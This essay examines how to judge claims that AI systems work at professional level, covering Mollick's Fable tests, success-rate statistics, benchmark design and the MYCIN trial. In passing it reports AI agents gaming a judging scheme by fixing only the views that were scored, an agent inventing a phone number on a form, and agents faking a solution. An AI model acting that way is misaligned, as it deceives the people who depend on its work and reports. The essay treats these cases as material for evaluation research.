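The business test began with the prompt "launch a business to make me money". Mollick wanted at least $20,000 within a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning, before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, wrote a marketing plan and set prices. When it asked whether it could start sending public-records requests, Mollick told it to make a demonstration instead, because he worried that a live business would take customers' money and give them something poor in return.

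Mollick is an entrepreneurship professor who evaluates business plans all the time, so his good opinion of this one is some evidence of its quality. But he had asked for a profitable business, and nobody knows whether this one would have made a profit. Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20 to 40 percent. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet, and Mollick suspected that a person would have to spend a few hours a week filling the gap. The test is therefore evidence that Fable can write a plan worthy of good MBA students, but hardly any evidence that it can run a company.

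For the humanities test, Mollick chose a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. It had 6,000 pages of reading, and a committee of students called the final exam "impossible and inhumane". Mollick asked Fable for a fun version that would teach people about poetry without punishing them. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere, and had other agents criticise the text and check it against the sources. Mollick also checked the site, with the help of other advanced AI systems, and found no major errors. He thought the site would have taken people months to make.

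This time Mollick had to give feedback more than once. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests, and he told Fable it was "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The next attempt was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but found none of them on its own. Someone who sees only the finished website would reasonably credit Fable with good taste, though some of that taste came from Mollick's feedback.

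The last of the four was academic research. Mollick asked Fable to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship and do original work on it. He judged the paper himself, in his own field, and his first impression was very favourable. Mowshowitz called the work "actually interesting and useful". But according to 新智元, Fable responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, and the paper grew to 182 pages. Nearly all of Mollick's projects had AI critics or judges, but these only found and patched faults, without checking whether the whole work had become too long. Mollick thinks that knowing when your own work isn't good enough is a large part of being an expert. By that standard, the 182-page version is better evidence of whether Fable is an expert than the first draft is.

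Mollick had run similar tests before, and *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026) covers the wider background. In April 2026 he gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a decade-old folder of crowdfunding data and got a paper from four prompts. According to Velikov's *Sign of the Future*, the literature and statistics were real and Mollick would have been happy to see work of that quality from a second-year doctoral student, but the hypothesis was "not that interesting". Fable 5.2's paper seven months later exceeded the same standard. This is decent evidence of progress because the judge was the same and the task was similar, but it is still only one paper per model. *On Jagged AGI*, by lennxa, also quotes Mollick's warning that scores can change dramatically with the phrasing of a question.

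Mollick's independence makes his verdicts more credible. Eric Topol, introducing their conversation in Topol and Mollick, stresses that Mollick evaluates new models independently and takes no funding from AI companies. Still, most readers have to take Mollick's word for what happened. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, found the demonstration convincing assuming Mollick was honest, which Downes thought was a fair assumption. Downes could not run the tests himself because he could not afford more than a few minutes of Fable at a time.

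### From a few successes to a success rate

A simple calculation shows how much a few successes can prove. Suppose a system succeeds at a fraction *p* of the tasks in a large pool, such as reports on small manufacturers. If it attempts *n* tasks chosen at random from the pool, once each, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at all of them is *pⁿ*.

A long run of successes is unlikely when *p* is low, so it is evidence against low values of *p*. Statisticians usually reject any value that would have given the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. The lowest value they don't reject satisfies *pⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*). They call this the lower 95 percent confidence bound.

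| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lower 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

After one success, the lower bound on a system's success rate, at 95 percent confidence, is only 5 percent. A system that fails at nineteen tasks out of twenty would still succeed on its first attempt one time in twenty. A single success therefore can't rule out a true rate of 5 percent, though it doesn't show that this rate is likely. Supporting a claim of 95 percent reliability at the same confidence level, on this kind of evidence alone, would take 59 successes without a failure.

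If Mollick's four tests were random draws and all four counted as successes, the bound would be 47 percent. A stricter judge might pass only two, requiring the Auden course to be good without Mollick's corrections and the business to be running. The bound would then fall to about 10 percent. With so few tests, the bound depends as much on what the judge counts as success as on how well the system performs.

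Mollick did not choose the tests at random either. He wanted hard challenges from different fields, and a random sample of office work would probably have been easier. Choosing tasks can therefore make a system look worse as well as better. But the formula does not apply here, because nobody knows what pool of tasks the four tests represent.

A sample also stops being fair once the people or systems under test know what is in it. This happened in Mollick's project to build 3D worlds. According to 新智元, the agents decided that a new version of a world had to beat the old one in a blind vote by a panel of AI judges, based on screenshots from 12 fixed views. The teams soon learned to repair whatever was visible in those views. The lead agent noticed and banned the practice, but until then a version could score higher without the world as a whole getting better.

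### When someone chooses which success to show

The calculation above counts every attempt. Demonstrations usually reach the public in another way: someone tries several things and shows the best.

If a system succeeds 20 percent of the time, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. It therefore has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who runs it ten times will probably get an impressive result, even though the system fails four times out of five.

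This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If a thousand people each try a system once, and it succeeds one time in a hundred, somebody will almost certainly have a success to post. The people who failed have less reason to write about it. Even careful writers choose examples that will interest their readers. In June, Mollick explained that many of Fable's most impressive results would interest only a small portion of his readers, so he showed them games, which were more accessible.

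Suppose a reader is undecided whether the system succeeds 90 percent or 20 percent of the time. How much such a demonstration should change her mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the 90 percent rate is correct, divided by its probability if the 20 percent rate is correct.

If the system made one attempt, and the demonstrator had promised to publish the result whatever it was, the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A reader who began at even odds should now be about 82 percent confident that the system is the better one. If the demonstrator instead made ten attempts and showed one success, the reader may see the same report, but it is much weaker evidence. The better system would almost always succeed at least once in ten attempts, and the worse one would do so 89 percent of the time, so the ratio is about 1/0.89, or 1.1. The reader's confidence should rise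 only from 50 percent to 53 percent.

The missing attempts would provide far more evidence than the published one. Suppose the demonstrator published all ten and nine were successes. The 90 percent system would be about 95,000 times more likely than the 20 percent system to produce that record. This would be overwhelming evidence for the better system, even with the failure included, whereas the best report alone barely strengthens the case.

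These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and real attempts often aren't. If a model misunderstands one kind of company, it may fail on every such company in the same way, and the demonstrator will learn little more from ten tries than from one. The phrasing of the prompt also matters, as in the warning that lennxa quotes. If the demonstrator uses one prompt throughout, the results depend on that prompt as well as on the model.

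Selection does much less harm, and a low success rate is tolerable, when anyone can easily check the results. If a system makes a thousand attempts at a theorem and one proof passes the computer's check, the theorem is true, and the other 999 attempts only add to the cost of running the system. In the lock maker example, the company would have to work out which of ten reports was the good one, and that could take as long as writing it.

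### Earlier demonstrations

People were offering impressive pieces of work as signs of AGI well before Fable. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searched the web and returned a long report with citations. Altman roughly estimated that it could do a "single-digit percentage" of all economically valuable tasks. This kind of estimate fits the charter's definition because it covers a whole population of tasks. But he presented it as an impression, not a measurement, and a single-digit percentage is far below the charter's "most".

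Two months later, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that he thought OpenAI's o3 was AGI. He suggested that doubters ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Asking lots of questions is a better test than relying on one finished product, because each answer is another sample of the model's work. But Cowen's readers could not work out a success rate, because he had not recorded the questions or marked the answers against a standard. Mollick was more cautious about the same model, writing in the passage that Willison reproduced that it often took human expertise to find out where such systems worked and where they didn't.

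In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia declared that AGI had arrived, and defined it as the ability to figure things out. In its main example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to lead the company's relations with software developers. The agent takes about half an hour to look through professional profiles, recorded talks and social media, choose one promising candidate, and draft a message to her. The example illustrates Sequoia's definition well, but it is incomplete evidence that the agent can do a recruiter's job. A recruiter's success depends on whether the candidate replies, takes the job and turns out to be good at it, and the example ends before any of that is known.

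All three demonstrations were surprising at the time, but surprise is a poor guide to professional level because it comes from comparing a system with earlier machines. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, noticed the same thing in reactions to a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) that Claude agents built from scratch. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering compressed into days, while critics were unimpressed. Both could be right, because enthusiasts were comparing the compiler with what AI could do before and critics were comparing it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

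### The case for looking closely at a few tasks

A single demonstration is excellent evidence against a claim of impossibility. If someone holds that no AI could ever find a publishable result without help, one genuine example refutes that. This is true even if the example was selected from many failed attempts, because the claim was that no attempt could succeed.

Open-world evaluations can also cover work that benchmarks miss. Kapoor and colleagues define them as studies of long, messy, real-world tasks, with few attempts and close reading of the system's logs. The compiler cost about $20,000 to build, so repeating such a project hundreds of times to get a precise average would be too expensive. Benchmarks also need tasks that people can specify exactly and mark automatically, and developers can train their models on tasks like that. Benchmarks can underestimate systems too. An agent that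 could do the work may fail because a CAPTCHA blocks it, but in a small study a researcher can solve the CAPTCHA for it.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. To find out what is becoming possible, they think it makes more sense to give a system plenty of resources and help it around incidental obstacles. What a few well-funded researchers can do with an agent today may soon be available to everyone, so a best case gives institutions some warning. This is a good reason to use demonstrations as forecasts, but it does not support the claim that a system already works at a professional level. Kapoor and colleagues do not make that claim, and they write that a single success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

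In their own first experiment, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Within 45 minutes it had made a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. A close look at the agent's work showed that development and submission cost $25, while checking on the progress of Apple's review cost about $975.

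A pass/fail score would record a success but leave out important details in the logs. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a crash in the surrounding software, and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with other things. The app had a sound switch that did nothing. But the agent also cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3 without anyone suggesting it. A company considering an agent for this work would want to know about the invented phone number at least as much as about Apple's approval.

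Kirgis and colleagues applied a similar approach to research. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and received one question, six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power and web access. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their paper.

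The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Even so, the logs support their verdict. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

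Fable 5.2 did something very similar three months later, when it responded to each criticism of its entrepreneurship paper with another analysis. Counting successes would not have revealed the similarity, since Mollick liked his paper and the NeurIPS researchers rejected theirs. Because the models, tasks and judges were all different, the shared fault may well be a general weakness, and later researchers can test for it specifically.

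The same arithmetic applies to failures. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it fails twice in a row with probability (1 − *p*)². This falls below 5 percent only when *p* is above 78 percent, so two failures in two attempts don't rule out that a system usually succeeds. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own Codex software, reproduced nearly all the faults, but it used one of the same two questions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) titled their summary of the study *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which is a stronger claim than two cases can support, though they call the findings tentative in the text. They also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on AI progress, which could influence their research, and say they looked for collaborators who did not all share it. Fable 5.2 came out after the study, so the result doesn't show how it would do.

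### What a demonstrator should publish

The most useful thing to publish is a count of all the attempts, including practice runs, abandoned attempts, and attempts with other models. For example, Kirgis and colleagues recount that three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2, a system built by the company Sakana, went to blind review at a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Reporting that one out of three succeeded is much more informative than reporting only "AI writes accepted paper", though it makes the result much less impressive.

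It isn't always obvious what counts as an attempt. Claude estimated that the 3D worlds took about 25,000 separate agent tasks, most of them as small as scoring one image. A sensible rule is to count attempts by who chooses which output to keep. If the system writes ten drafts and picks the best by itself, that is one attempt, because any customer would benefit from the same selection. It counts as ten attempts if a person picks the draft, and that person's judgement is then part of the result.

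With enough attempts, the demonstrator can report a success rate. Kapoor and colleagues recommend giving the success rate for a given budget, or pass@*k*, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries. The system that succeeds 20 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 20 percent and a pass@10 of 89 percent. Pass@1 matters to a company that will commission one report and rely on it, while pass@10 matters to a mathematician who can check ten proofs automatically. The demonstrator should also report costs, since ten tries may cost ten times as much.

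Readers also need all the prompts, in full and in order, including the feedback, and a record of when and why people intervened in any other way. "Make it better" contributes little, but "this is too long, and the second half repeats the first" supplies a judgement that the system failed to make. In the essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and faked a solution. With human guidance, one of them succeeded. A report of that success that left out the guidance would have misled readers about what the agent could do.

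Whoever runs a demonstration should also state beforehand what a success would show. Much of the argument over the compiler arose because its builder had not made clear whether he was testing if an agent could work productively for a long time or if it could make software that people could use. Mollick's business test is similarly ambiguous because the prompt was about making money, but the verdict was about a plan.

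Finally, testers should publish the failures themselves, with the logs where possible. From a count alone, readers can learn how often the lock-maker reports went wrong, but not whether the problem was a clumsy paragraph or an invented set of accounts. Logs from long tasks can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so the people who ran the test will not catch everything. Kapoor and colleagues found the invented phone number only in a later round of review, after Apple had received it.

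## Choosing tasks that stand for a profession

Even a demonstrator who publishes every attempt can only report how often the system succeeded at the tasks she tried. If those tasks were all reports on small manufacturers, but analysts spend most of their week on other work, the success rate is weak evidence that the system could do an analyst's job. For a fair test, someone has to list what people in the profession do, decide how much each duty should count, choose real assignments based on the list, and keep those assignments from the developers of the systems being tested.

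### Listing the duties

The usual starting point is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations. The 2025 release breaks them down into 18,797 tasks. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used this release to compare occupations with the skills that people write for AI agents. According to the paper, most tasks in O\*NET have an importance score, which is the average of survey respondents' ratings on a five-point scale. Pay data has to come from elsewhere, usually the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

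O\*NET is broad but too coarse for research. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of that occupation's 15 tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that almost everything an AI engineer does involves software. A tester following that task description could ask the system to do anything from repairing a spreadsheet macro to inventing a new way to train models.

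Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore made a finer list for this one field in June 2026. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, is divided into monitoring experiments in progress, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping public services reliable, and each of these is divided again into particular tasks. The researchers split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They took extra care over decisions that call for taste, such as whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI makes them.

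They then rated how far current AI automated each task:

- 0: people do not use AI for it
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for looking things up or polishing text
- 2: AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives
- 3: AI does large chunks under close direction
- 4: AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves
- 5: AI does all of it with little or no human involvement

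The ratings are the researchers' own opinions, as they acknowledge, and much stronger models have come out since June. The list itself will probably stay useful for longer, because it shows which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. Epoch calls the opposite mistake, extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure, "streetlighting". Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, saw a similar problem in existing tests of AI research, which mostly cover software engineering and neglect coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. A system could do very well on those tests and still choose experiments that aren't needed.

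A list of what people do now can also include work that a machine could skip. Epoch's example is writing a memo to summarise the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share them another way. The memo still belongs in the test if it is for the client.

### Deciding how much each duty counts

Suppose the manufacturer's research department, which reported on the lock maker, has three duties. The table gives invented figures for one month and the share of each kind of assignment that an AI system completes to a professional standard.

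| Duty | Assignments | Hours | Hourly pay | Total wages | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking figures | 60 | 100 | $30 | $3,000 | 90% |
| Writing company reports | 30 | 200 | $60 | $12,000 | 70% |
| Advising executives on what to investigate | 10 | 100 | $150 | $15,000 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 400 | | $30,000 | |

The system's overall score is the average of its three success rates, weighted by each duty's share of the total:

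| Weighted by | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of assignments | 0.60 × 90 + 0.30 × 70 + 0.10 × 20 | 77% |
| Hours | 0.25 × 90 + 0.50 × 70 + 0.25 × 20 | 62.5% |
| Wages | 0.10 × 90 + 0.40 × 70 + 0.50 × 20 | 47% |

The same system, with the same results, can do more than three quarters of the department's work or less than half of it, depending on whether the work is measured in assignments, hours or wages. The right measure depends on the claim. A manager who wants to know how often a request will come back finished should count assignments, while one who wants to know how much staff time the system could free should use hours. OpenAI's charter is about economically valuable work, so wages fit it best, and 77 percent is the wrong figure to quote in support of a claim about the charter.

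Many benchmarks give every item the same weight. In the example, that would produce a score of 60 percent. If "checking figures" were then split into checking sales, costs and exchange rates, with a 90 percent success rate on each, the list would have five items and the score would rise to 72 percent. Epoch hopes its list will help track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, and that fraction has the same weakness. A list that separates tasks finely wherever automation is uneven is good for spotting progress, but the number of items in a category doesn't show how much work the category involves. Weighting by time would solve this. Chan and colleagues suggest, for other reasons, that AI companies record how their researchers divide their time, and such records would supply the weights.

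O\*NET's importance ratings are averages of opinions, and nobody has established that a task rated 4 deserves twice the weight of a task rated 2. Their appeal is that they already exist. For a duty in which a single failure can be a disaster, such as spotting false accounts at the lock maker, a minimum success rate makes more sense than any weight.

### Drawing the tasks and keeping them secret

Ideally the tester would take every assignment the department received in the past year, including those it abandoned, and pick at random within each duty, a method called stratified sampling. With 200 tasks weighted by hours, she would draw 50 assignments to check figures, 100 company reports and 50 requests for advice. If she instead drew at random from all the assignments together, only about 20 of the 200 would be requests for advice, and she would have a poor estimate for the duty that accounts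 for half the wages.

The sampled tasks should also cover the range of difficulty within each duty. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto 1,016 occupations. Even within the kinds of work the benchmarks cover, task complexity varied so much that it is hard to tell from the scores what an agent can and can't do.

Few companies will share a year of confidential work with outsiders, so people who build benchmarks ask experts for examples. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) had professionals upload finished projects that had taken days or weeks. These are much more realistic than invented assignments. But an analyst who is asked for a past project will probably choose one that went well and is easy to explain, and the reports she abandoned will be left out.

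Another problem is that developers may train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident. Sun and colleagues released only 150 of their 1,490 tasks, and they plan to replace published tasks with private ones from time to time. If all the tasks were secret, outsiders could not check whether the questions were fair. Publishing a tenth seems a good compromise as long as that tenth resembles the rest, and Sun and colleagues tested this and found that it does.

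### Three benchmarks and what they leave out

*Agents' Last Exam* aims to cover as many kinds of digital work as possible. The benchmark *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests work that people would like to hand over to AI. For their benchmark *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the fields in which they expect the strongest models to be worth the most money.

| Benchmark | Size | How the designers chose tasks | Best score | What the choice leaves out |
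|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | 130 tasks, 35 occupations | Duties that workers want to delegate | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) | Work that people would rather keep |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks, 55 subfields | Experts' finished projects, across digital occupations | 45.9% on 122 public tasks (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) | Physical work, and projects without a checkable result |
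| GDPx | 206 tasks, 11 fields | Difficult work in fields with high expected AI revenue | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | Government, real estate and insurance, and easier work in every field |

The first two best scores both happen to be 45.9 percent, but they measure different things. The JobBench score is the average share of available marks on the harder half of the tasks, while the *Agents' Last Exam* score is the share of tasks the system completed in full. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4 percent on *Agents' Last Exam*.

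JobBench's tasks come from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over duties in their own occupation. The survey, reported in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), started with O\*NET's 18,796 tasks and kept only the 2,131 that people do on a computer and more than once a month. This excluded duties that come up once a year, however important. For JobBench, Li and colleagues then selected occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages, and dropped duties that could not be digitised or evaluated.

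Reporters most wanted to delegate checking reference materials for facts. One of the resulting JobBench tasks is to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, identify the communities most at risk, and assemble material for an editor. This is serious journalism, but a reporter's job also includes deciding that the water supply is worth investigating. JobBench will not test that decision if reporters prefer to make it themselves.

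The last filter affects the score more directly. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agents had, between them, met more than 90 percent of the marking requirements. This was to make sure that the requirements were achievable, and it must have removed some badly written tasks. But it would also remove a good task that was too hard for every agent they tried. JobBench scores are therefore probably higher than the same systems would get on a random sample of the duties that workers want to delegate. Li and colleagues advise against using the benchmark to decide whether AI can replace workers. It also has fewer than four tasks per occupation, which is too few to answer that question for any one profession.

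*Agents' Last Exam* has the best coverage of the three. Sun and colleagues grouped O\*NET occupations that use similar software in similar ways, and left out sectors whose main work is not digital. When they sorted 16 earlier benchmarks into their 55 subfields, 13 had no tasks. In June the strongest system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, completed fewer than 10 percent of the tasks in the hardest tier. The November leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gives results for the whole public set instead of that tier, so its results can't be compared directly with the June figure.

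The public set has far fewer tasks than the full collection. It has 19 each in business, computing and health, two in law and one in social science. If a system completed both legal tasks, and the two are treated as a random draw, the formula for a run of successes would give a lower 95 percent bound of only 22 percent on its success rate at legal work. The top scores are also closer than they look as percentages. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 56 of the 122 tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 53 each, and GPT-6 Astra completed 52.

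Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think it is a mistake to base a benchmark on O\*NET or on shares of the economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit from the strongest models. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design, biology, materials science and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Fourteen specialist companies helped write the tasks. This choice of fields is sensible for telling the best models apart, and the research fields make GDPx relevant to claims about AI scientists. GDPx is much less suitable for claims about most paid work, since it deliberately leaves out large parts of the economy.

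Kan and colleagues set out to write GDPx tasks that current models could seldom solve. At the launch in early November, the best score was 12 percent, and nearly every model scored zero in law and finance. Lawyers spend much of their time on easier tasks, so a zero in law doesn't mean that AI can do none of their work. JobBench's filter, by contrast, removed tasks that were too hard for AI. Both sets of designers chose tasks partly by how well AI did on them, so neither benchmark's scores estimate the share of a profession's work that AI can do.

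Refusals also lower some GDPx scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the strongest models have safety classifiers, which block requests that look dangerous and sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. The paper includes a second ranking without those fields. The main ranking is more useful to a biologist who needs the work done, since a refusal doesn't help her, while the second is better for judging what a model is able to do.

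The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the difference between the two November leaderboards. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9 percent on *Agents' Last Exam* and 10.9 percent on *GDPx*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.4 percent on the first and, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website, 12 percent on the second. The grading and harnesses also differ, but both benchmarks consist of difficult professional work, and a reader's impression of these models would depend heavily on which one they saw.

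### Work that is easy to test

All three benchmarks are biased toward tasks that someone can specify completely and mark reliably. Sun and colleagues, for example, would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no objective way to check the result. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing role-playing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. However, designing a new game is closer to what a game designer does than reproducing an existing one.

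The same thing happens in mathematics. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on its podcast that the main bottleneck for a collection of research problems was finding suitable ones. Each had to be interesting and unsolved, with a solution that a computer could verify, and he admitted that this combination is somewhat unnatural. Plenty of good mathematics consists of finding a better definition or a new way of seeing an old result, and no program can mark that.

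This bias probably raises AI's scores. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski described tests in which an AI has to recreate a program without seeing its code. It can run the original as often as it likes to compare outputs, so it always knows how much is left to do. In one test, AI recreated a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. An analyst working out what a chief executive is worried about has nothing like this to check against. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of economically valuable work, including OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expected progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but found the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

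A tester can at least report how much she left out. Suppose 60 percent of a profession's hours go on work she can test, and the system succeeds at 80 percent of it. Its overall score would be 48 percent (0.60 × 80) if it failed at everything else, and 88 percent (48 + 40) if it succeeded. Her result is therefore a range from 48 to 88 percent, which she can narrow only by finding better ways to test the other 40 percent of the work. For research, the untested part would include choosing the question, so the range might be very wide.

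Even the testable part sometimes gets less checking than it seems to. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In one, the agent had to write a script that uploads a table of users. Six tests checked things like whether the script ran and whether a non-empty file was in the right place, but none compared the file with the original table. In 13 of the 25 tasks, a system could alter the source data and still pass every test.

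### Writing down what a colleague already knows

The analyst knew, without being told, that the lock maker had been for sale three years earlier. She also knew which of the company's spreadsheets was out of date and that the chief executive distrusted forecasts. Hua and colleagues draw on studies of how people work, including one of ship navigation teams, to argue that much professional knowledge is spread across documents, instruments and colleagues. This knowledge also differs between workplaces. Anyone who turns the report on the lock maker into a benchmark task has to decide how to handle it.

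If the task leaves out context, the AI may fail for lack of a fact that any employee would have had, as even a brilliant analyst might on her first morning. But a task writer who collects the relevant facts in a folder has already done part of the analyst's work, because deciding which facts are relevant is a large part of writing a good report. Hua and colleagues make this point about grants, where drafting a review from a prepared dossier is different work from finding the evidence in a whole archive, although the finished review may look the same.

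Li and colleagues tried to address this by giving the agent files that can conflict, so that it has to work out which to trust. That is an improvement on a folder of consistent files, but the average JobBench task has 3.9 reference files and none has more than 15. A real office has thousands, and some important information is shared only in conversation.

Hua and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state which materials it supplies, which ones the system has to find, and at what stage of the work the task begins. A tester could also run the same assignment twice, once with the prepared folder and once with the company's archive and a colleague who answers questions but volunteers nothing. If the system does well with the folder and badly with the archive, whoever prepared the folder was doing a good deal of the analyst's job.

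## Setting the human standard and grading the work

To show that a system works at a professional level, a tester needs good tasks and also has to decide which professionals to compare it with, how much time and help they get, and who marks the results.

AI researchers faced these decisions in the 1970s, when a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that used specialists' knowledge to recommend drugs for serious infections. In an early trial, the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment, so the results were hard to interpret. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a later trial in which the judges did not know the source of any recommendation.

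A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, including viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous ones. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each received a written summary of every case. The human prescribers could consult any book and take as long as they liked. All the prescribers had to choose drugs before knowing which organism had caused the infection. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

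Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, judged the prescriptions. They saw them in random order and in a standard format, and nobody told them that one of the prescribers was a computer program. For each case they wrote their own recommendation, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. In the table, the first two marks count as acceptable.

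| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases that most judges accepted, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
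| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80, too small a margin to show that it was better. The result does support the claim that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists did on these ten cases.

This did not make MYCIN generally intelligent, or even a general doctor. It could advise on meningitis and on bacteria in the blood because people had given it detailed knowledge of those conditions, taken from specialists, journals and hundreds of patient records. A person had to take the history, examine the patient and write the summary before MYCIN could start. In the terms of DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, it performed like an expert at one kind of decision, the only kind the trial tested.

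### Which humans, and under what conditions

MYCIN's rating was more than twice the student's and about ten points above the average specialist's. But most judges accepted its advice in seven out of ten cases, no more often than they accepted the treatment the patients had received. Each comparison is a fair test of a different claim.

The ordinary specialist is the right standard for definitions like Mollick's or DeepMind's, which refer to the majority or the median of skilled people. Someone who says that an AI does world-class research has to compare it with a leading expert. An employer should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the work, which can be a much lower standard. If the manufacturer's analyst has no time to study the lock maker, the alternative to the AI's report may be a trainee's report or none. An AI that does better than the trainee is worth using but may be well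 below professional level.

The professional who would otherwise do the work now often uses AI as well. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, polling shows that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. An AI working alone is therefore often competing with a professional who uses a similar AI and corrects its mistakes. It could outperform an unaided analyst but not one with the same tools. The unaided human is the natural standard for most definitions of AGI, but the assisted human matters more to a company considering replacing its analyst with AI.

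Time and information also matter. Stanford's prescribers had a summary and unlimited time, while the doctors at the county hospital were treating a sick patient. To be safe, the county doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, although one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight. As a result, they never missed a treatable organism, and they would have had a perfect score if Yu and colleagues had checked only whether the drugs would work. The trial also used judges to catch the harm that unnecessary drugs can do.

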